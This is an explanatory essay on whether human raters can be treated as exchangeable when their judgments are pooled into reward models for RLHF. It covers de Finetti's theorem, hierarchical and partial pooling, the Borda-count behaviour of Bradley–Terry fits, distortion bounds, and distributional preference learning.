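# Is it legitimate to treat human raters as exchangeable when aggregating values for AI?

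## What it means to treat raters as exchangeable

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge what the systems write. A developer fits a statistical model to these judgments and then trains the AI system to write text that the model scores highly. Raters often disagree, so the developer has to decide what one rater's judgments indicate about another's. Most commonly, developers treat the raters as exchangeable, which means roughly that shuffling their names would not change the statistical model. This assumption about statistical inference is easy to confuse with the view that every rater ought to count equally, which is about fairness, but someone can hold either one without the other.

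Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) give an example of the disagreement in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. A person whose job was to provoke a chatbot wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied that this was great and that it would be there when the person returned. Of the 104 raters in the United States who judged the conversation, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Nine of the 25 White raters (36%) called it unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%). The gaps were smaller by age (55% of Generation Z raters against 67% of those in Generation X or older) and by gender (61% of women against 55% of men).

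Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence make Black raters more sensitive to a mention of lynching. One conversation and 48 people are too few to test that, though in their wider analysis of 252 raters, race, gender and age did help predict safety ratings. The bar for "unsafe" was also low, because each rater answered many questions about the chatbot's last reply and a single "unsafe" answer made that rater's overall verdict unsafe. Even so, if a developer wants one label for this conversation, the label depends on who rates it. A majority of all 104 raters judged it unsafe, but well under half of the 25 White raters did.

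### From judgments to a trained system

The usual way to train a model on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. First, developers take a language model that can already predict the next word of a text and fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. Then they show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, since most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives a number to any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher numbers.

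Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a public collection of feedback from 1,500 people. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The participant preferred the second answer. To learn from a choice like this, developers need a formula that connects choices to rewards, and most use the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $y_w$ is the answer that the rater picked and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over, then

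$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the better answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only differences matter: adding ten to every reward would leave all the probabilities as they were. Given $n$ comparisons, developers choose the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable:

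$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

The index $i$ in this sum counts comparisons. There is no index for people. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, makes the same observation about the standard objective: it drops the annotator. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) the derivation begins one step earlier, with $n$ annotators who each have a utility $u_i(x,y)$ of their own. When annotator $i$ compares two answers, random noise shifts each utility a little and the annotator picks whichever comes out higher. With noise of a particular shape (the Gumbel distribution) this gives every annotator a personal Bradley–Terry formula, and so a personal probability $P_i$ of preferring one answer to the other. The next line of the derivation averages them,

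$$\bar p = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n}{n},$$

and the reward model's task is to fit $\bar p$. The differences between people are there in the $u_i$ and gone in the average.

Some developers collect scores as well as comparisons, or in place of them. HelpSteer2, for instance, is a dataset in which each answer has scores for qualities such as coherence and verbosity, and a developer can fit a reward model to predict those scores directly. The last stage is the same in either case. It seeks the language model $\pi$ that maximises

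$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where the second term is a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how heavy the penalty is. By this point the raters' only influence on the system runs through $r$.

### Exchangeability and three urns

The formal definition concerns the joint probability of a set of quantities. In Bernardo and Smith (2000), *Bayesian Theory*, the quantities $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are exchangeable under a probability model if

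$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p(x_{s(1)}, \dots, x_{s(n)})$$

for every reordering $s$ of the labels $1, \dots, n$. Bernardo and Smith put the idea in one word: the labels are "uninformative". Let $x_i$ be 1 if rater $i$ calls the lynching-tree conversation unsafe and 0 otherwise. In an exchangeable model the probability of any pattern of verdicts then depends only on how many ones it contains. Nine White and sixteen Black raters said unsafe, 25 people in all. Suppose it had been sixteen White and nine Black raters. The total is still 25, so an exchangeable model has to give this reversed pattern exactly the same probability as the real one.

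Exchangeable quantities need not be independent. Saunders (2026), in *Am I Allowed a Hierarchy?*, uses an urn with three red balls and two blue ones, from which someone draws without putting anything back. The chance of red, blue, red is

$$\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot\tfrac{2}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{5},$$

and the chance of blue, red, red is

$$\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{5}.$$

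Every order of two reds and one blue has this same probability, so the draws are exchangeable. But they still affect one another, because the chance that the second ball is red is one half if the first was red and three quarters if it was blue.

Independent quantities can also fail to be exchangeable. Saunders's example has three urns with one red ball each. The first also holds one blue ball, the second two and the third three. Someone draws one ball from each urn in turn. The draws are independent, but red, blue, red has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac1{12}$ and blue, red, red has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac1{24}$. The order matters because a draw's position identifies its urn, and the urns have different chances of giving red. Similarly, ratings are not exchangeable for a developer who knows which raters are strict and which are lenient.

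### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out around 1930 what a judgment of exchangeability commits a person to. Take an infinite sequence of quantities, each 0 or 1, and suppose that every finite stretch of it is exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem there is then a probability distribution $Q$ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for any $n$ of the quantities with $k$ ones among them,

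$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{k} (1-\theta)^{n-k} \, dQ(\theta).$$

Anyone who judges the sequence exchangeable must reason as if each quantity came from a separate toss of the same coin, which lands on 1 with unknown probability $\theta$. This $\theta$ is the long-run share of ones, and $Q$ represents what the person believes about it before seeing any data. For the 104 raters, $\theta$ would be the share of "unsafe" verdicts in an endless sequence of raters like them.

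George Pólya's urn illustrates the theorem. It starts with two red balls and one blue. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, so every draw changes the odds for the next one. Red, blue, red has probability $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac35 = \tfrac1{10}$, and so does blue, red, red. Saunders explains that one can get the same probabilities for every sequence of colours without the urn, by drawing $\theta$ once from the Beta(2,1) distribution, which leans towards high values, and then tossing a coin with that chance of red as many times as necessary.

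The theorem leads to a hierarchical model when it applies at two levels. Suppose that each rater's own judgments are exchangeable among themselves. Then rater $i$ has a personal rate $\theta_i$, say a general readiness to call things unsafe. Suppose further that the raters are exchangeable with one another. Then $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ is itself an exchangeable sequence, and the general form of the theorem, which covers numbers of any kind, applies to it in turn. The rates behave like independent draws from a common distribution $G$, which is also unknown:

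$$x_{ij} \mid \theta_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\theta_i), \qquad \theta_i \mid G \sim G, \qquad G \sim \text{a prior distribution}.$$

Treating raters as exchangeable leads to a hierarchical model, in which every rater has a parameter and the parameters share a distribution that the data help to estimate. Donald and Swanson (2025), in *An Aldous-Hoover type representation for row exchangeable arrays*, prove a version of this representation for any population of agents who each take a series of actions. They illustrate it with a broken souvenir machine that mangles every penny it presses. Each penny has its own chance of landing heads, but the machine's tendencies affect them all, so tossing a few pennies tells you something about the next one. In the same way, a developer can learn about a new rater from the judgments of past raters.

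The theorem requires an infinite sequence, meaning one that could in principle be extended for ever. Suppose a developer keeps only the items on which two raters split, so that exactly one says "unsafe", and each rater is equally likely to be that one. The two verdicts are exchangeable, but no distribution $Q$ can produce them. Because the raters never both say "unsafe", $\theta$ would have to be 0 with certainty, and because they never both say "safe", it would also have to be 1 with certainty. The theorem doesn't apply to Saunders's first urn either, because nobody can draw a sixth ball from it.

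This usually matters very little to a developer in practice. Bernardo and Smith cite a result of Diaconis and Freedman showing that when $n$ quantities belong to an exchangeable sequence of much greater length $N$, treating the sequence as infinite causes no important distortion. A hundred crowdworkers from a labour market of many thousands easily meet that condition. A fixed panel of a dozen in-house experts may not, because they are not a sample from a larger group.

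### Partial exchangeability

A modeller is often willing to shuffle some labels but not others. Bernardo and Smith describe a drug trial with several doses, both sexes and a wide range of ages. Few people would treat all the subjects' responses as exchangeable, but many would do so for subjects of the same sex and similar age on the same dose. This is called partial exchangeability. Each quantity has an additional label, and the modeller treats quantities as exchangeable separately within each group that shares a label.

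*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) retells de Finetti's example of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, all the tosses are exchangeable. If they are completely different, the tosses form two separate sequences, and the results of one give no information about the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of the first coin still give some information about the second, but less directly. Raters from two countries, or from two political parties, are probably most like the coins that look almost alike.

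Diaconis (2022), in *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables*, gives the mathematics for two groups, $n$ men and $m$ women with a yes-or-no outcome. If $S$ of the men and $T$ of the women have outcome 1, the probability of the data is

$$\int_{[0,1]^2} p^{S}(1-p)^{n-S}\, \theta^{T}(1-\theta)^{m-T}\, d\mu(p,\theta).$$

The model now has two rates, $p$ for the men and $\theta$ for the women, and a joint prior $\mu$ over both. Someone who thinks sex is practically irrelevant to the outcome will choose a prior under which the two rates are almost certainly close. De Finetti proposed a prior proportional to $e^{-A(p-\theta)^2}$, where a larger $A$ means the modeller more strongly expects the rates to be close.

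We can apply the formula to the White and Black raters of the lynching-tree conversation instead of the men and women, counting "unsure" together with "safe". When $A = 0$, one group's ratings don't affect the forecast for the other, and the formula gives a 37% chance that the next White rater says "unsafe" and a 68% chance that the next Black rater does. As $A$ grows, the forecasts move towards each other, and in the limit of full exchangeability both are 52%. The data are the same throughout, so even with 48 raters, changing only the prior judgment about whether the group label matters can move each forecast by about fifteen percentage points.

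The extra label can also be a quantity. Fortini and Petrone imagine a treatment trial in several hospitals. If every hospital uses the same dose, a statistician who knows nothing else about them has no reason to distinguish them and can treat their success rates as exchangeable. If each uses a different dose, the hospitals' labels are informative, and the prior should give hospitals with similar doses similar success rates. A rater's age or position on a political scale could enter a model in the same way. In Saunders's more general version, a modeller includes the information that distinguishes the cases as predictors and treats the cases as exchangeable with respect to the rest.

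### Judgments, raters and items

The claim that raters are exchangeable can leave two further assumptions unstated, because each rating is identified by the item rated as well as by the rater. Homan and colleagues' 104 raters all judged the same 350 conversations, which gives a table of 36,400 verdicts, with a row for each rater and a column for each conversation. A model of this table can assume that the rows are exchangeable, that the columns are, or that the verdicts within a row are.

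Within a row, exchangeability assumes that the order of a rater's judgments doesn't matter. This rules out fatigue, practice and changes of mind. A reader comment under *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, illustrates how strong this assumption is with two strings of 24 zeros and ones. Both contain twelve ones, scattered in the first string and in a single unbroken run in the second. An exchangeable model has to make the same forecast for the next digit after either string. If the digits were a rater's verdicts, a supervisor who saw the second string would probably wonder whether the rater had been reading the conversations.

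The earlier examples illustrate exchangeability among the rows, which is the assumption about people. Raters can differ greatly under this assumption, as long as the modeller cannot tell from a rater's identifying label which way that rater will differ. Statisticians have argued about whether calling things exchangeable amounts to calling them similar, but the definition does not require similarity.

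Columns need more care, and Donald and Swanson distinguish two symmetries for them. In a row exchangeable table, each rater's judgments can be shuffled separately. That makes sense when every rater has judged different items, as in PRISM, which has one participant per conversation according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). It makes no sense in Homan and colleagues' table, where column 17 is the same conversation for everyone, because shuffling each row separately would put different conversations in the same column. Bernardo and Smith give an extreme case in which a second sequence repeats the first entry for entry. Each sequence is exchangeable on its own, but shuffling only one of them destroys the match. Two raters' judgments match in a similar but weaker way when both raters respond to the same feature of the same text.

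The weaker symmetry, called separate exchangeability, allows one reordering of the raters and one reordering of the items, the latter applying to all raters at once. David Aldous and Douglas Hoover independently found what tables with this symmetry look like. Every entry behaves as if it came from a formula

$$x_{ij} = g(\alpha, \beta_i, \eta_j, \lambda_{ij}),$$

in which the four inputs are independent random numbers. One can read $\alpha$ as whatever the whole table has in common, $\beta_i$ as what is peculiar to rater $i$, $\eta_j$ as what is peculiar to item $j$, and $\lambda_{ij}$ as what is left over for this rater on this item. A harsh rater and a nasty conversation both produce "unsafe" verdicts. When many raters judge the same items, as in Homan and colleagues' table, the data can separate the two. In PRISM they can do so only with the help of a model of the text.

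Reward models never treat items as exchangeable, since the text of the prompt and the answer goes into $r(x,y)$. By Liu and colleagues' count, a reward model that uses the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA describes each prompt and answer with 4,096 numbers. The standard reward model has no input describing the person who made the judgment, so it treats raters as exchangeable.

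### What the modeller knows, and what the modeller throws away

For Fortini and Petrone, exchangeability expresses the information of the person who assigns the probabilities and is not a physical property of the things in question. On their account, it is a mistake to ask whether raters really are exchangeable as if inspecting the raters could settle it. Suppose someone draws balls with replacement from an urn of unknown composition. The composition is already fixed, and nobody picked it from a prior distribution. The prior and the exchangeability are part of the observer's description of what he or she has yet to learn.

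Saunders's three unequal urns illustrate the same point if somebody shuffles them out of sight before the draws begin. The urns differ as much as before, but the observer no longer knows which comes first. The sequence red, blue, red now has probability $\tfrac1{12}$, as does blue, red, red. The draws are now exchangeable for the observer, but not for the person who shuffled the urns. Similarly, a developer can be certain that raters differ and still have no idea which rater differs in which direction. *Hierarchical Modeling*, a statistics tutorial, presents this kind of ignorance as the usual reason for using hierarchical models, since the modeller knows that behaviour varies between contexts but has no way to order the contexts in advance.

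One reader of the Gelman post had analysed the randomised trials in the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical evidence, as exchangeable, and calls this a choice about which information to use. A trial known only to be in the database is exchangeable with all the others there, but once we learn that it is a phase 2 trial, we should compare it with phase 2 trials. Another reader argues that there are always distinguishing features if we look closely enough, so the only way to reach exchangeability is to ignore them. A reply in the same discussion says that in regression, exchangeability is required when no predictor is available, but when one is available, assuming exchangeability means setting its coefficient to exactly zero, which will be false in almost any real problem.

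That gives developers a partial defence. A modeller who has no information about the raters has to treat them symmetrically, and nobody can learn about future raters from past ones without assuming some symmetry of this kind. But developers often have no information because they, or whoever published the data, discarded it. *Whose Gold?* gives the example of HelpSteer2, which comes with scores that its makers had already combined for each answer and has no annotator identities. Few datasets have several people judge the same item and record who made each judgment. One of them, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts.

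Deleting the rater identifiers imposes exchangeability, because swapping names that are not in the data cannot affect a model. It also imposes the stronger assumption that all judgments of an item are interchangeable, whoever made them. With identifiers, a modeller can see that the same person made two judgments and can give that person a parameter. If Homan and colleagues' table lost its rater labels, it would still show the 61 "unsafe" verdicts on the lynching-tree conversation, but nobody could check whether the same 61 people had objected to other conversations about race, or to everything. A developer who keeps the identifiers but knows nothing else about the raters can still fit the hierarchical model above. A developer who leaves the identifiers out of the training objective, as in the standard Bradley–Terry fit, makes the same assumption as one who never had them.

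Whether raters are exchangeable doesn't determine how much each rater ought to count. A developer who knows a great deal about the raters might reject exchangeability for good statistical reasons and still weight them all equally because fairness requires it.

### Three treatments of the same data

Once the identifiers are available, there are three ways to use them. Raj compares all three on the same PRISM data, in which participants scored answers from 0 to 100. Participants differ in how much of the scale they use and where on it they start, so Raj converts the output of one shared reward model into predicted scores with a slope and an offset. Complete pooling fits one slope and offset to everybody's data. No pooling fits a separate pair for each rater, using only that rater's scores. Partial pooling also fits a separate pair for each rater but pulls it towards the average, more strongly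 when the rater's own data give a less precise estimate. Across 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting scores not used in fitting was 25.5 points with complete pooling, 23.7 with no pooling and 23.3 with partial pooling. All three methods treat raters as exchangeable, because none uses any information about a rater except that rater's scores, but they allow for different amounts of variation between raters. As Saunders points out, a hierarchical model becomes complete pooling when that variation is zero and no pooling when it is infinite, so a developer who accepts exchangeability still has to find out, or decide, how much raters vary.

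## One reward model for all raters

Raj lost little accuracy with complete pooling, but was only correcting for how raters use a scale. Pooling is harder to defend when raters want different answers, because a single reward function can rank two answers in only one order. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write that the usual view treats annotators as "interchangeable" and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. They argue that if the conflicts are real, fitting a reward amounts to a vote, and we can ask which voting rule the developer has adopted.

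### The Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the standard method of fitting one reward model to all raters. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, carelessness, and the instructions the rater was following.

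Take one prompt with $m$ possible answers. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins, over all raters, and set $p(a,a)=\tfrac12$. The Borda count of $a$ is its average share of wins:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b).$$

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted an equivalent election rule in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival that the voter puts lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted Bradley–Terry reward $\hat r$ ranks answers in exactly this order:

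$$\hat r(a) > \hat r(b) \iff BC(a) > BC(b).$$

The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws the pairs uniformly at random, and can assign any reward to each answer. It makes no assumptions about what the raters want.

Halpern and colleagues have a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero. For answer $a$ this works out as

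$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big).$$

The left side is $m$ times the Borda count of $a$. The right side is $f(\hat r(a))$, where $f(t)=\sum_b \sigma(t-\hat r(b))$ is the same function for every answer and always increases with $t$. So the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward. The equation is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry found it again. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry all assumed that the choices came from a single Bradley–Terry model.

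The proof also works when some answers come up in comparisons more often than others. The Borda count then weights each rival by how often it appears, so the ranking depends on the developer's choice of comparisons as well as on the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers. Sixty per cent of raters value $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value $b$ at 3 and the rest at 1. Everyone values $c$ at 2. Answer $a$ has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 and 2), and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But 90% of raters prefer $b$ to $c$, which gives $b$ a Borda count of 0.60 against 0.57 for $a$, so the fitted reward puts $b$ first. If $c$ made up less than a quarter of the answers drawn for comparison, $a$ would come first. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many near-copies of one answer. A developer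 could therefore reverse a ranking, without any rater changing their opinion, by sampling more paraphrases.

No real reward model meets the conditions exactly, because developers have few comparisons per prompt and the model has to generalise from one text to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the prediction on a small artificial problem in which the alternatives were numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every rater's utility was $a$. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters had utility $2a$ and half had zero, so the average was still $a$. Average utility therefore rose steadily, but the Borda count dropped from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, where raters started to disagree. The fitted reward followed the Borda count closely. Halpern and colleagues describe the general tendency as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, and the classic complaint about the Borda count is that it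 rewards blandness.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a company that trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, among other things, whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts low-income students a great deal.

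Suppose that 80% of raters get a utility of 1 from other content and 0 from the aid information, while 20% get 10 from the aid information and 0 from other content. If each rater picks the option they prefer, other content wins 80% of the comparisons, and its fitted reward is higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$. But average utility is $0.2\times 10 = 2$ for the aid information and $0.8\times 1 = 0.8$ for other content, so the reward model ranks the two in the wrong order.

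The customers in the original story are richer than students in general, but recruiting more representative raters would help only if it changed the majority. With these utilities, the aid information is better on average whenever low-income students make up more than one eleventh of the population, but it wins most comparisons only when they make up more than half. When their share is between about 9% and 50%, even a perfectly representative panel produces the wrong order, because the raters' choices show which option each of them prefers but not how much it matters to them.

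Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that more data cannot solve this in general. Suppose everyone in two populations values $a$ at 0. In the first, half the raters value $b$ at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value $b$ at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Raters in both populations split evenly between $a$ and $b$, so any algorithm that learns only from comparisons must rank the two answers the same way in both, and will be wrong in one of them.

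Real raters are inconsistent, which helps a little because people waver more when they care less. Suppose the students choose with Bradley–Terry noise. Other content then wins 58.5% of comparisons, although the aid information is clearly better on average. If low-income students gained only 3 from the aid information instead of 10, other content would win 59.4% and would be better on average, at 0.8 against 0.6. The win rates in the two cases differ by only about one percentage point because $\sigma$ flattens out. Once a rater is nearly certain to choose one option, stronger feelings barely change the data.

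*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same effect as a reweighting of people. It gives each user a vector of tastes and assumes that the differences between answers follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit then points in the direction of a weighted average of the users' vectors. Each user's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ across comparisons, where $p$ is the user's probability of choosing the first answer. A comparison in which the user picks one answer 73% of the time contributes 0.20 to this average, and one in which they pick it 99% of the time contributes 0.01. As a user's preferences get stronger, their weight falls only about as fast as their vector grows, so their total pull on the result levels off. Beyond some point, only the direction of their preferences affects the result. The paper's conclusion that the fit ignores the most confident users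 altogether in the limit is therefore slightly too strong.

To fix this, they replace the usual loss with one that counts only whether the reward ranks each compared pair the way the rater did. They prove that this recovers the order of average utilities if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that deviations above and below the average are equally likely. In a test with simulated users calibrated to real people, disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8%. But in the student-aid example, a few people are far above the average and many are slightly below it, so the new loss would still favour other content.

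Calling all this an error assumes that average utility is the right target and that we can compare one person's 10 with another's 1. Some people will think an 80% majority should prevail. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the Pell Grant outcome is hard to defend on any view that gives weight to need, and the developer did not deliberately choose it.

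Dropping the raters' identities also limits which voting rules a developer could use instead. Suppose one rater ranks three answers $b, a, c$ and another ranks them $c, a, b$, so both put $a$ second. Now suppose the rankings are $a, b, c$ and $c, b, a$, so one rater puts $a$ first and the other puts it last. Every pair splits one to one in both cases, so the comparison data are identical without rater identifiers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a rule can work from such data only if swapping comparisons between two people never changes its result. This condition is stronger than ordinary anonymity in voting, which requires only that swapping two people's whole rankings never changes the result. Among rules that award points by position in each person's ranking, only the Borda count (or an equivalent rescaling of it) qualifies. A developer who wanted to count first choices would need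 to know which comparisons came from the same rater.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Ranking two answers in the wrong order matters little if they are almost equally good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss using distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the best average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the trained policy achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users might get a third of what was possible.

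They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry formula, preferring $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. A higher $\beta$ means that users choose more consistently. They consider one prompt at a time and let the number of comparisons go to infinity, so the bounds leave out errors from small samples and from generalising between prompts. Many of them involve the quantity

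$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large.

| Method | Distortion when the policy can move freely | Distortion when it must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, at most $D^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $D$ | At least $D$ |

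The results for RLHF also cover direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Nash learning from human feedback also does without a single reward. It treats training as a game between two policies and looks for one that no other allowed policy can beat in more than half of comparisons. Such a policy can't lose more than half of comparisons to the allowed policy with the highest average utility, which is the main step in the proof of the method's bound.

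Gölz and colleagues suggest that a plausible value for $\beta$ is about 4.6, which corresponds to a user picking a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. At that value, $D$ is 2.34, and the upper limit for RLHF is about 5.5 when the policy can move freely.

Their argument that every method must lose something resembles the student-aid example. Suppose $\beta = 4.6$ and about 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preferences exactly offset the majority's weak ones, so every comparison splits evenly. The special answer has more than twice the average utility of the others, but nobody could identify it from the data. The impossibility depends on having a single comparison from each user. With many repeated comparisons from each person, and a record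 of who made them, a developer could estimate everyone's utilities and avoid the loss.

RLHF's exponential loss has a different cause. Suppose again that $\beta=4.6$, and that 4% of users value answer $b$ at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 96% value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.22 and $b$ at 0. Against $c$, $b$ wins 4.9% of comparisons and $a$ wins 4.6%. If almost every comparison involves $c$, then $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$, although 70% of users would choose $a$ over $b$. Suppose also that the reference model almost never writes $c$, so the trained model cannot write it often either. Training then pushes the model towards $b$, which has an average utility of 0.04, rather than $a$, which has 0.21. At $\beta=10$, the same construction can make the average utility of $a$ about 600 times that of $b$.

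The example requires comparisons that often include an answer the model rarely gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply that shares an author with the original paper, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch. They study RLHF with a cap on the rewards. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly as $\beta B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the reference model writes it. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order $\beta$, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor.

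A developer who collects comparisons of the reference model's own answers is therefore fairly safe from the worst result, but one who reuses public data may not be. In the PRISM example about the South African president, for instance, the two answers came from different companies' models. Distortion is also averaged over everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee for the whole population does not extend to subgroups, so even the best method in the table could serve low-income students badly.

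### Incentives to misreport

All of these results assume that raters choose honestly. Voters can sometimes gain by lying under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that pooled reward models inherit the problem. Suppose three raters rank the answers $A, B, C$ and two rank them $B, A, C$. If an answer gets one point for each pairwise win, $A$ gets eight points and $B$ gets seven. But if the two supporters of $B$ pretend to prefer $C$ to $A$, then $A$ drops to six points and $B$ wins with seven.

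To do this deliberately, a rater has to know roughly how the others will vote and which answers are in contention. A crowdworker who sees a few random pairs probably knows neither, and has little reason to care. An organised group that supplies feedback to a public chatbot is a more plausible threat. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one proposed defence, the "Median-of-MLEs" of Kleine Buening and colleagues. It is approximately strategyproof, meaning that raters can gain little by manipulating their labels. As the name suggests, it takes a median of several fitted models, whereas the standard method fits one model to all the labels.

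### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect disagreement without knowing who the raters are. Their distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible rewards where an ordinary reward model gives it one number. In the simpler version the range for answer $a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $s_a$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

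$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version divides the range into ten fixed values and estimates a probability for each. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the text affects how people judge the answer. The share of variation that the text does explain, $r^2$, gives a summary for a whole dataset.

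The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Because the prompt could reveal which criterion applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. For the normal version, $r^2$ was lower on the mixture (0.53) than on the helpfulness data (0.89) or the harmlessness data (0.77), so the method did pick up the conflict. They then used each reward model to score a safe answer and a harmful one to each of 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The distributional models did worse when answers were ranked by their average scores (31% and 32%). When the researchers ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each distribution,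 so that a serious objection counted heavily, the rates fell to 20% and 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell by about two points.

These results are useful, but they come from a conflict between two sets of instructions, with labels supplied by a language model, and disagreement among people is messier. Even the single-criterion datasets didn't reach an $r^2$ of 1, since careless judgments widen the distribution just as real differences in values do. The formula also treats the rewards of $a$ and $b$ as independent draws, as if a different person had judged each answer. A developer can use the method to find contentious answers, but it doesn't show who objects to them. It also still learns from anonymous comparisons, which have been shown not to determine average utility.

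### The case for a single reward

Still, most chatbots that people find useful come from roughly this procedure. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, try to explain why it works even though it violates conditions that voting theorists consider basic. One is Condorcet consistency, which requires that an answer come first if a majority prefers it to each of the others. The Borda count violated this condition in the earlier three-answer example, where it chose $b$ even though most raters preferred $a$ to either rival.

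Xiao and colleagues observe that developers usually have only one person judge each pair, because a second label for every comparison would double the cost. Every $p(a,b)$ in the data is then 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda count is its number of wins. An answer that won all its comparisons has more wins than any other, so the fitted reward must rank it first. They prove that with one label per pair, the pooled fit satisfies Condorcet consistency, and that if the majority preferences form a complete ranking, the fit recovers all of it.

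The theorem is correct, but the "majority" for each pair is the one person who judged it. Suppose 60% of people prefer $a$ to each of three rivals, and a different random rater judges each pair. The chance that $a$ wins all three is $0.6^3$, or about 22%. Otherwise, the labels don't show $a$ beating every rival, and the theorem doesn't protect it. Sometimes one rater ranks all the answers to a prompt, as in the OpenAI procedure that Xiao and colleagues cite, where labelers ranked between four and nine. The data for that prompt then contain only one person's opinion, and different people's values mix only because the reward model generalises across prompts.

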